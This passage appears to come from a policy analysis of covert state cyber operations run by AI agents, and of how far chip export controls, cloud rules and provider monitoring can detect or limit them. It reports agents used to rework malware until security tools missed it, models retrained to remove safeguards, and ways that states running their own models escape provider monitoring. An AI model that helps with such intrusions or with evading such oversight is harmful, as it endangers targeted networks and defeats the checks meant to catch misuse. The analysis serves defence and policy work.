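The attacks that some targets already face can hide a small agent operation, but probably not a large one. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) reports that Taiwan's National Security Bureau logged 2.63 million intrusion attempts a day against government networks in 2025. If 5,000 agents used one in ten of their steps to attempt an intrusion on those networks, they would add 2.4 million attempts a day and nearly double the total. Eight agents would add only about 4,000. The bureau may count attempts differently, but the difference between the two operations is too large to depend on the exact definition.

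Victims of a cyberattack usually can't tell whether AI was used. CNAS (2026) says the US government has no systematic way to determine whether an attack involved new AI capabilities or conventional methods. Victims also can't work out how many chips the attacker has from the stolen password or strange program they find.

Network operators and security firms can sometimes connect incidents at different victims, but attackers can use AI to make this harder. Lawfare describes SilkParasite, an espionage group that uses AI to support its work rather than to do the hacking. According to the security firm Bitdefender, the group regularly changes its servers, encryption and file names. Anthropic found that GTG-20006, the group with links to Russian espionage, used agents to test its malware against security products and rebuild it until the products no longer detected it. Both techniques need persistence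 more than large numbers of chips.

### Foreign intelligence

Spies and intercepted communications can reveal an operation with no visible building or power signature. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends using spies, leaks, whistleblowers and communications surveillance to find secret AI work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that splitting training over many small clusters would weaken satellite surveillance, but whistleblower programmes could still work.

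The machines need few people to maintain them. Parshall assumes one hands-on repair a year for every 16 chips, so 234 chips would need about one every four weeks. Human reviewers are a bigger risk to secrecy. If people had to approve the agents' work as often as in the 2025 campaign, the operation would employ an estimated 500 to 830 reviewers, any of whom could talk to a foreign agency or a journalist. Relying less on human approval would make the operation easier to keep secret and cheaper to staff.

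### How the known operations came to light

The table lists state-linked or suspected operations that used AI and how outsiders learned of them.

| Operation | How it came to light |
|---|---|
| GTG-1002 and GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking or state-sponsored operators | Anthropic saw their use of Claude |
| GTG-20006, Russian espionage | Anthropic saw its use of Claude, and Microsoft reported one of its methods |
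| Intrusion into Taiwanese government systems | Dream found the operators' files online |
| Campaign against Thailand, Afghanistan and Taiwan | Hunt.io found 13 servers with the operators' logs |
| Chinese groups using DeepSeek and other open models | The Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 was watching the groups |
| Artex break-ins at American agencies | American officials described them to the press |

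Nobody found any of these operations through satellites, power use or chip sales. This is unsurprising, since most could have run on less than one server.

GTG-20006 is the most useful case because two companies saw different parts of it. Anthropic saw the group's planning and more than 20 targets. In July 2026, Microsoft described how the attackers delivered malware through hotel Wi-Fi. Without Anthropic's view, the hotel attacks would still have become public, but outsiders would have known much less about the AI behind them.

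Two of the six entries were discovered because the operators left files or servers exposed, a mistake an agency with its own chips could also make.

### Operations on models that no provider watches

Lee, who studies technology and geopolitics in Asia at the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that Chinese models are making attacks harder to trace and stop. Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies that make these models don't report on criminal use. Lee's main evidence is TeamT5's finding that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open models for reconnaissance and malware development. TeamT5's chief analyst said DeepSeek has "very low cyber guardrails."

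Targets can still see the intrusion, and Lee's own examples support this. TeamT5 observed the DeepSeek-assisted groups without help from DeepSeek, and Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that AI agents had broken into government systems.

But a target usually sees less of an operation than a provider does, and later. Dream reconstructed much of the Taiwanese operation but couldn't determine which model the attackers had used. The attack was in early July, and the public learned of it in mid-August. A provider that notices an attack in progress can also close the attacker's account, as Anthropic did in 2025, while a target can only defend its own network.

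Attackers can last for years when outsiders see only the intrusions, as a conventional Chinese hacking operation shows. QTFY, a contractor group whose employer's clients included China's Ministry of State Security, operated from May 2018 to June 2026. It broke into American energy laboratories and the National Institutes of Health in September 2024, but the Justice Department did not seize its scanning and relay platforms until August 2026.

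Lee is therefore right that the world loses early warning when attackers move to Chinese models, although it doesn't lose sight of the attacks completely. Better reporting by Chinese companies would restore only part of that warning. DeepSeek could report what customers do on its own service, but not what a spy agency does with a downloaded copy. The same limit applies to an American developer that publishes its model's parameters.

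### How access to compute changes exposure

The 5,000 agents need about 0.03% of the H100e in China. They would need 59% of the stock of a state with only 1,000 H100e, even if all of its chips were as efficient as the GB300. Universities and companies in that state would notice that most of the country's AI chips were unavailable. To avoid this, or if its chips were older, the state would have to borrow compute, and a foreign company could then see the account or even the prompts.

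However, compute scarcity doesn't force a state to expose small operations. A state with 1,000 H100s can run about 900 intrusion agents at home, on a site that draws about one megawatt, which is too little for satellites to identify the site reliably. It has to choose between secrecy and size only if it wants thousands of agents.

The known cases don't show that a chip shortage exposes states, since Chinese operators were caught using Claude even though China has plenty of chips. Some of them may have had no access to government chips. Even in a country with millions of chips, a cloud service can be easier for an individual hacker to get than a server.

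An agency that avoids providers has to use weaker agents. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the open-weight GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once. That was the best result the security firm Irregular had recorded from an openly available model, but it was still behind the leading models. As the gap narrows, states with plenty of chips have less reason to use a foreign service, while states without them will still need someone else's compute for large operations. A state's exposure to providers may therefore depend more on its own compute than it has so far.

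The United States could hide such an operation most easily. The 5,000 agents would use 0.002% of the country's compute, and an American agency could run them on leading closed models as well as open ones. American providers are unlikely to report their own government's work as misuse, so operations on American models can escape public reporting, much as those on Chinese models can.

American companies own most of the chips that other states might rent, so renting tends to expose foreign operations to firms under US jurisdiction. The US government doesn't automatically see what those firms see, but unlike the Chinese government, it can demand their records.

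The Chinese government has to judge American operations mostly from the outside. Its investigators would have to find an operation in the victims' networks or learn of it through Chinese spies.

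## What can compute governance and monitoring do about it?

Controls on chips can hold back the largest AI programmes, and companies that run models can catch operations as small as eight agents. Neither is much use against a few thousand agents running on chips a state already has. Many of the rules are based on the assumption that the danger lies in training a powerful model, which takes far more hardware than most covert operations do.

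### Chip export controls

American export controls require a licence to sell the best AI chips to China and certain other countries. To prevent an operation of 10,000 intrusion agents in China, the controls would have to leave the country with fewer than about 1,200 H100e. Even if they had kept out every foreign chip, China would still have about 904,000 H100e of Chinese-made chips, by ChinaTalk's count. An operation of 100,000 agents would use 1.3% of those in the central case, or 12% if the chips served agents no better than H100s do.

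Controls can also make chips more expensive, but even if rental prices tripled, running 5,000 agents for four weeks would cost only about $2.1 million.

Controls matter more to a small, isolated state. A state with 1,000 H100s can run about 900 intrusion agents, so a control that keeps it from buying more limits the size of its operations. But a single smuggled order of 2,400 H100s, the size of one Epoch AI lists, would more than triple its capacity.

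Enforcers would therefore have to stop almost every shipment, and they are far from doing so. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. Even if enforcers had stopped 99% of those chips, the rest would draw more than 15 megawatts, enough to run 100,000 agents, which need about 10 megawatts.

Some of the gaps were in the policy itself. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme the Biden administration had issued in its last days. That left unclear whether Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still needed licences until the department settled the question about a year later. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) explains that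 the licence requirement depends on where the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, wherever the chips go. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that nobody knows how many chips companies exported in the meantime, and that data centres may go on using them.

The rules for legal sales to China also rely on the buyers. Conditions published in the Federal Register (2026) in January require the buyer to screen its own customers, to keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely. A Chinese company would have to turn away its own country's security services, which is hard to imagine if they insisted. The conditions also limit a chip's total shipments to China and Macau to half of what the seller ships to US customers.

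### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent chips abroad that it was not allowed to buy. The Commerce Department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

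The new rule took effect on 19 November. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists "coordinated cyber-espionage" and "weaponized disinformation" among its reasons, and mentions running advanced models as well as training them. So BIS had such operations in mind, but it set the threshold too high to catch most of them.

The rule requires a supplier to get a licence to export or transfer chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide more than the permitted amount of compute to companies from China or other embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that this limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, which share resources and balance work between them. The rule also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after the chips arrive.

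In the central case, 5,000 intrusion agents need close to the threshold of roughly 750 H100e, so whether the operation exceeds it could depend on the chips' official rating. An operation of 100,000 agents would exceed the threshold about sixteenfold, unless it were split among sites that did not count as linked.

It's less clear whether the chips of several Chinese customers in one building count together. If they do, a small covert customer could push a data centre over the limit, or share one that already has a licence. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and how sites are added up to be key issues in the public comments, which close on 19 January 2027.

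The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule had a similar gap. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* explains that the rule treated sales as low-risk if they stayed below an annual allowance of 26.9 million TPP per buyer. That is about 1,700 H100e, enough for about 14,000 intrusion agents. An allowance that is tiny by the standards of training a leading model can still be ample for a spy agency.

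The rule also leaves out much of the world's compute, because it covers only overseas data centres. Most of the compute it leaves out is in the United States, where Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may legally build data centres and use them from abroad. American investigators could at least reach an operation run there.

Congress may give BIS broader powers. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS directly regulate remote access to controlled chips, license it and penalise violations. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). It then went to the Senate's banking committee, as Latham & Watkins explain. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) described it as still moving through Congress at the end of July, and on 4 December Nanos and colleagues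 listed it among legislation still to come.

The Act would give cloud controls a firmer legal basis. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier cloud deals "contestable". But the Act's effect depends on its definitions, and IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. Even a broad definition would not cover small operations unless BIS also lowered the threshold.

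### Checking the customer and the chip

A know-your-customer (KYC) rule could work below that threshold, because identifying a customer takes less effort than licensing one. Egan and Heim, whose proposal Ansari discusses, compare cloud companies to banks, which must watch for money laundering. The November rule already requires data centres and chip exporters to look into their customers' direct and indirect owners.

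The size threshold for such a duty determines what it covers. A threshold of one eight-chip server would cover any rented operation with more than about 170 intrusion agents, along with many start-ups and university groups. It would still miss an operation as small as the one in Taiwan.

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks work best against a customer who has no plausible cover. An embargoed state's ministry could not rent 234 chips under its own name, but a front company might, since the purchase would look ordinary. KYC would still make the operation riskier, because investigators can later use a name, a payment and a date to connect the account to other evidence.

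Location checks deal with the chip instead of the customer. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with a key stored in its hardware, and the server measures how long this takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that takes *t* seconds must come from within

*ct* / 2

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. Hong Kong is roughly 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. A chip that had moved there could not answer a server in Singapore in less than about 17 milliseconds, while one that had stayed in the city could answer in one or two. A late reply is weaker evidence than a fast one, because a slow network can also cause a delay.

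A location check would expose diverted chips and so make smuggling harder. It might also help to account for the million or so chips that cannot be traced through sales records. But it would not cover older chips or Chinese ones, and it would not show what a chip is doing. A chip rented to a covert customer would pass the check because it is where its owner said it would be. Cloud companies' existing records do not fill this gap, since Ansari notes that they show where a request was admitted and routed, but not which hardware processed it.

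### Training thresholds

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. An American order that required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations is no longer in force. Neither threshold covers inference, so a state can download a trained model and run it without crossing either one.

Could a regulator simply count inference as well? Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 49 billion active parameters. Over 28 days, 5,000 intrusion agents read about 3.9 trillion new tokens and write 0.3 trillion. This comes to

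2 × 49 billion × 4.2 trillion ≈ 4 × 10^23 operations

leaving out the work of looking back over earlier text. The whole operation would be about 25 times below the European threshold. Even 100,000 agents would use about 8 × 10^24 operations and stay under it.

A much lower threshold would cover ordinary businesses, because a popular chatbot uses as much inference compute as a large covert operation. Someone would also have to measure that compute, and a state that owns the chips would not report its own use.

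Compute thresholds are becoming less effective for training too. Pistillo and Villalobos, whom Ansari cites, describe four ways to build a highly capable model without crossing a threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller model or giving it more compute when it runs. Ansari estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls roughly threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today could be matched with 10^24 in about two years.

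Thresholds may still help indirectly by identifying the developers of powerful models before release, when the developers can still test the models for hacking skills or decide to keep the parameters private. A threshold cannot reverse the release of a model that is already available for download.

### Ansari's twenty mechanisms

If rules about training miss these operations, rules about inference might catch them. Ansari's study, dated September 2026, is the most systematic attempt to find out which ones could work. It examines twenty mechanisms in three groups:

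- Six monitoring mechanisms record what happens, for example by counting tokens or tracing requests to an account.
- Seven verification mechanisms provide evidence that the records are true. One is attestation, in which protected hardware certifies which program it ran.
- Seven enforcement mechanisms intervene, for example by filtering output, limiting the rate of requests or suspending a customer.

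Ansari rates each one on a four-point scale of readiness, using the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon.

| Rating | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially | 15 |
| Near-term | The technology exists but needs two to three years of integration or scaling | 2 |
| Requires R&D | Key components are missing and may take five to ten years | 2 |
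| Speculative | The idea exists only in academic work | 1 |

The fifteen mechanisms include token counting, account identification, output filters, rate limits and the ability to cut off a customer. Hardware attestation is near-term. Cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced a particular answer still need research, because producing them for a large model is far too slow and expensive. The speculative mechanism is measuring the electrical power each request uses.

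"Currently deployable" means only that the technology is on the market, not that a regulator could rely on it. For example, Ansari counts the reports that providers already publish on how their models perform in tests as deployable, although readers have to take the provider's word for the results.

Ansari then asks whom each mechanism would work against, distinguishing four roles and three levels of resources, up to a state's. Two roles matter most for covert operations: the "user", who sends requests to someone else's service, as the attackers who used Claude did, and the "deployer", who runs the model directly. The table counts the mechanisms rated adequate against each.

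| Role | Low capability | Medium capability | High capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| Deployer | 9 | 2 | 0 |

Ansari rates seventeen mechanisms as inadequate against a highly capable deployer and three as partial. Nearly all of them depend on an honest operator. A state that runs a model in its own data centre can switch off the filters, keep no logs and set no quotas.

Even the three partial ratings look generous for a covert operation. One is for rate limits, on the grounds that a deployer must still go through a commercial platform to reach commercial scale, but a spy agency doesn't need that scale. The other two are for attestation and for signatures on an agent's tool calls, which a state would find hard to forge, but a hacker's agents can try passwords without providing a signature.

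A fourth role in the study, the fine-tuner, retrains a model to remove its safeguards. Filters outside the model can still work after this retraining if someone else controls the platform. A state with an open-weight model and its own chips controls both the model and the platform, so it can retrain the model and turn off the filters.

Ansari assigned these ratings alone, and a second rater independently checked the readiness ratings for seven randomly chosen mechanisms. The two agreed on five and differed by one point on the others, where the second rater was more cautious both times. Their agreement was 0.74 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, or 0.53 if every disagreement is treated as equally serious. Ansari warns against reading much into so small a sample. The ratings of how well the mechanisms withstand adversaries matter more here, but the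 check does little to support them because it covered only readiness.

The finding that no mechanism was adequate is nonetheless hard to dispute, because Ansari generally assumed the strongest version of each mechanism on the market and rated some unfinished ones as if they were already available. The result also follows almost directly from the study's scope, because it covers mechanisms on commercial platforms and a state with its own chips does not need a platform.

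The three adequate ratings in the "user" row are more worrying, because states use commercial platforms. They suggest a provider should not expect its safeguards to stop a skilled intelligence service, even if every prompt passes through the provider's own machines.

### What providers can do

Model providers nevertheless have the best record of exposing AI operations, even small ones, because they can read the prompts.

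Rate limits make large operations more conspicuous. According to Ansari, Anthropic allows a customer 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens a minute on its lowest paid tier, and 4,000 requests and up to 10 million input tokens a minute on its highest standard tier. If only uncached input counts toward the limits, 5,000 intrusion agents would need about 3,200 accounts on the lowest tier or ten on the highest. Alibaba used more than 3,500 accounts at its peak, so a determined customer with a good reseller could get 3,200. Eight agents would need only about five lowest-tier accounts, and few providers would find that unusual.

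High usage tiers require little commitment. OpenAI's top tier, for example, requires a payment of only $1,000. A provider could ask for stronger proof of identity before allowing that much traffic. This would not affect small customers, but a large operation would have to either submit to the checks or manage thousands of small accounts.

Logs have to last long enough to be useful. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and approved customers can have their content excluded. Google keeps similar logs for 90 days, or 60 for certain powerful models. The attack on Taiwan became public about six weeks after it happened. If the agents had used OpenAI's models, the default logs would have expired by then, unless the company had noticed something earlier and saved them.

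Threat reports let other defenders look for the same attacker. They would be more useful if more companies published them, since an attacker can choose the provider with the weakest checks.

Better protection of API keys and cloud accounts would limit operations that run at someone else's expense. Providers already offer spending limits, alerts and lists of approved network addresses. At Opus 5's list prices, a key with a monthly limit of $10,000 would cover little more than one intrusion agent for four weeks, so running 5,000 agents for that long would take about 3,800 such keys.

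Small operations would still be possible. The attack on Taiwan would have cost less than $9,000 at those prices, so a single stolen key with that limit could have paid for the whole attack. An address list is a stronger defence for a small account, because the key then works only if the thief also controls a machine on the owner's network.

### Agreements between states

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. Officials could use the channel to ask questions before retaliating when they don't know whether they are facing the other state, a contractor or students with a scheduled fleet of agents, as in the case of GTG-10007. But the channel cannot stop an operation that either government has ordered, and each side would expect the other to deny its own operations.

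A treaty that capped the number of covert agents would be almost impossible to verify, because inspectors could hardly tell the agents' work from other inference. A treaty on large training runs would be easier to verify.

Agreements about targets would not depend on counting chips. If two states promised to leave nuclear safety agencies alone, each could watch its own agency for intrusions. Working out who was responsible would still be difficult, but the victim would have evidence of a breach. The operators in Taiwan targeted a nuclear safety agency with a handful of agents, so a limit on the size of operations would not have addressed what made that one dangerous.

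States could also agree to have their companies report serious misuse. Company reports are the most productive source of evidence, and the agreement would extend them to Chinese platforms. It would depend on each government letting its companies publish findings that might embarrass its own agencies.

### Is compute still a useful lever?

The case for governing AI through compute comes from Sastry and colleagues (2024). *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) summarises it as resting on three properties: compute is concentrated, can be measured, and can be withheld from particular users. Sastry and colleagues also say that large amounts of compute are easy to detect. Data and algorithms, by contrast, can be copied and sent anywhere.

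Critics argue that better algorithms and open weights are weakening compute governance. Alexander, whom Ansari also discusses, holds that highly capable open-weight models make control through compute partly obsolete, because running them does not depend on a few cloud companies. Defenders reply that controls still limit how good a country's models are and how large its biggest programmes can be. BIS, for example, says the new restrictions will make it harder for companies in countries of concern to train advanced models.

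The critics have the stronger case on detection, because thousands of agents draw too little power for satellites to find them reliably. Measuring a state's compute is not much more useful. A regulator who knew a state's stock of H100e exactly could still misjudge how many agents it could run by a factor of nine, because H100e ratings greatly understate how well some newer chips run agents.

Withholding compute works only against states that don't already have enough. China has far more than it needs to run thousands of agents. Refusing chips and cloud contracts to a state with 1,000 H100s would keep it from running thousands of intrusion agents, provided that smugglers and resellers did not supply the compute instead.

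Concentration has weakened the least. A few companies still design and make nearly all the leading chips, and five American companies own most of the world's AI compute. But this gives the United States more control over future supply than over chips that other countries already own, and a single operation needs very few of those.

Defenders of export controls claim that they limit the largest covert programmes, and this is well supported. Secret research on the scale of a leading AI company would take an estimated 78% of the chips in China, so every shipment that controls prevent makes such a project harder. The claim that controls also lower the quality of the models available is plausible but harder to prove. Open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, trail closed American ones in cyber tests. A shortage of chips probably contributes to this gap, but differences in data, staff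 and methods may also contribute, and nobody has separated their effects.

Export controls that slow Chinese AI companies also affect other countries, because many states that cannot train a good model rely on the open-weight models these companies publish. If the controls set DeepSeek or Moonshot back by a few months, every hacking group that uses their models also gets better agents later. This may be the most important effect of chip controls on covert operations, but it is only a delay, and it also holds back defenders who use the same models.

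Critics and defenders of compute governance are mostly talking about different amounts of compute. The critics are right that governance can do little about hundreds or thousands of H100 equivalents, which is all that most covert operations need, but the defenders are right that it can work for hundreds of thousands or more.

### What the controls cost

Monitoring inference intrudes on privacy more than monitoring training does, because prompts can contain a patient's symptoms or a lawyer's draft, while training records describe a company's project. Ansari compares monitoring individual requests to communications surveillance and finds it unresolved whether existing privacy laws would allow monitoring as detailed as enforcement needs. Longer logs would help investigators but also give thieves and governments more data to take. Counting tokens and checking the identity of large customers are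 less intrusive and would be enough to flag an operation running thousands of agents on a single provider.

Chip and cloud rules cost companies business, as SemiAnalysis' count of delayed and cancelled deals shows. Nanos and colleagues relay reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had put related loans on hold. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the US if they meet reporting requirements, so much of the burden falls on local firms. BIS did exempt commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops, which spares some harmless uses.

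These costs are easier to justify for slowing the training of advanced models than for defending against covert agents, because most of the lost business involves far more chips than a covert operation would use.

Strict monitoring can also drive attackers to models that nobody monitors. A hacker whom Anthropic bans can download a DeepSeek model the same day. The hacker usually ends up with a weaker model, while defenders lose the provider's early warning. The switch probably favours defenders when the target is well-defended software, because weaker models often fail completely against it. It favours the attacker when the operation relies on old flaws and predictable passwords, because an open-weight model is good enough to exploit them.

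| Instrument | What it reaches | Likely effect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Frontier-scale programmes, and thousands of agents in states with few chips | Prevents or delays some, and raises the price of others | Thousands of agents in China, and small operations anywhere |
| US remote-access rule | Rented operations above about 750 H100e, or some 6,300 intrusion agents | Requires a licence | Smaller rentals, and chips in the United States |
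| KYC for cloud companies | Rented operations above whatever size the rule sets | Makes them riskier and leaves a record | Convincing front companies, and a state's own chips |
| Chip location checks | New chips diverted to another country | Reveals smuggling | What any chip is doing, and chips that stay where they should |
| Training-compute thresholds | Developers of powerful models | Allows checks before release | All use of a finished model |
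| Monitoring and reporting by providers | Operations of any size on a monitored service | Reveals them and can interrupt them | Open-weight models on other hardware |
| Limits on accounts and API keys | Operations that need many accounts or large stolen budgets | Makes them slower and more conspicuous | A handful of agents |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | Incidents that either government might misread | May prevent retaliation by mistake | Operations that a government denies |
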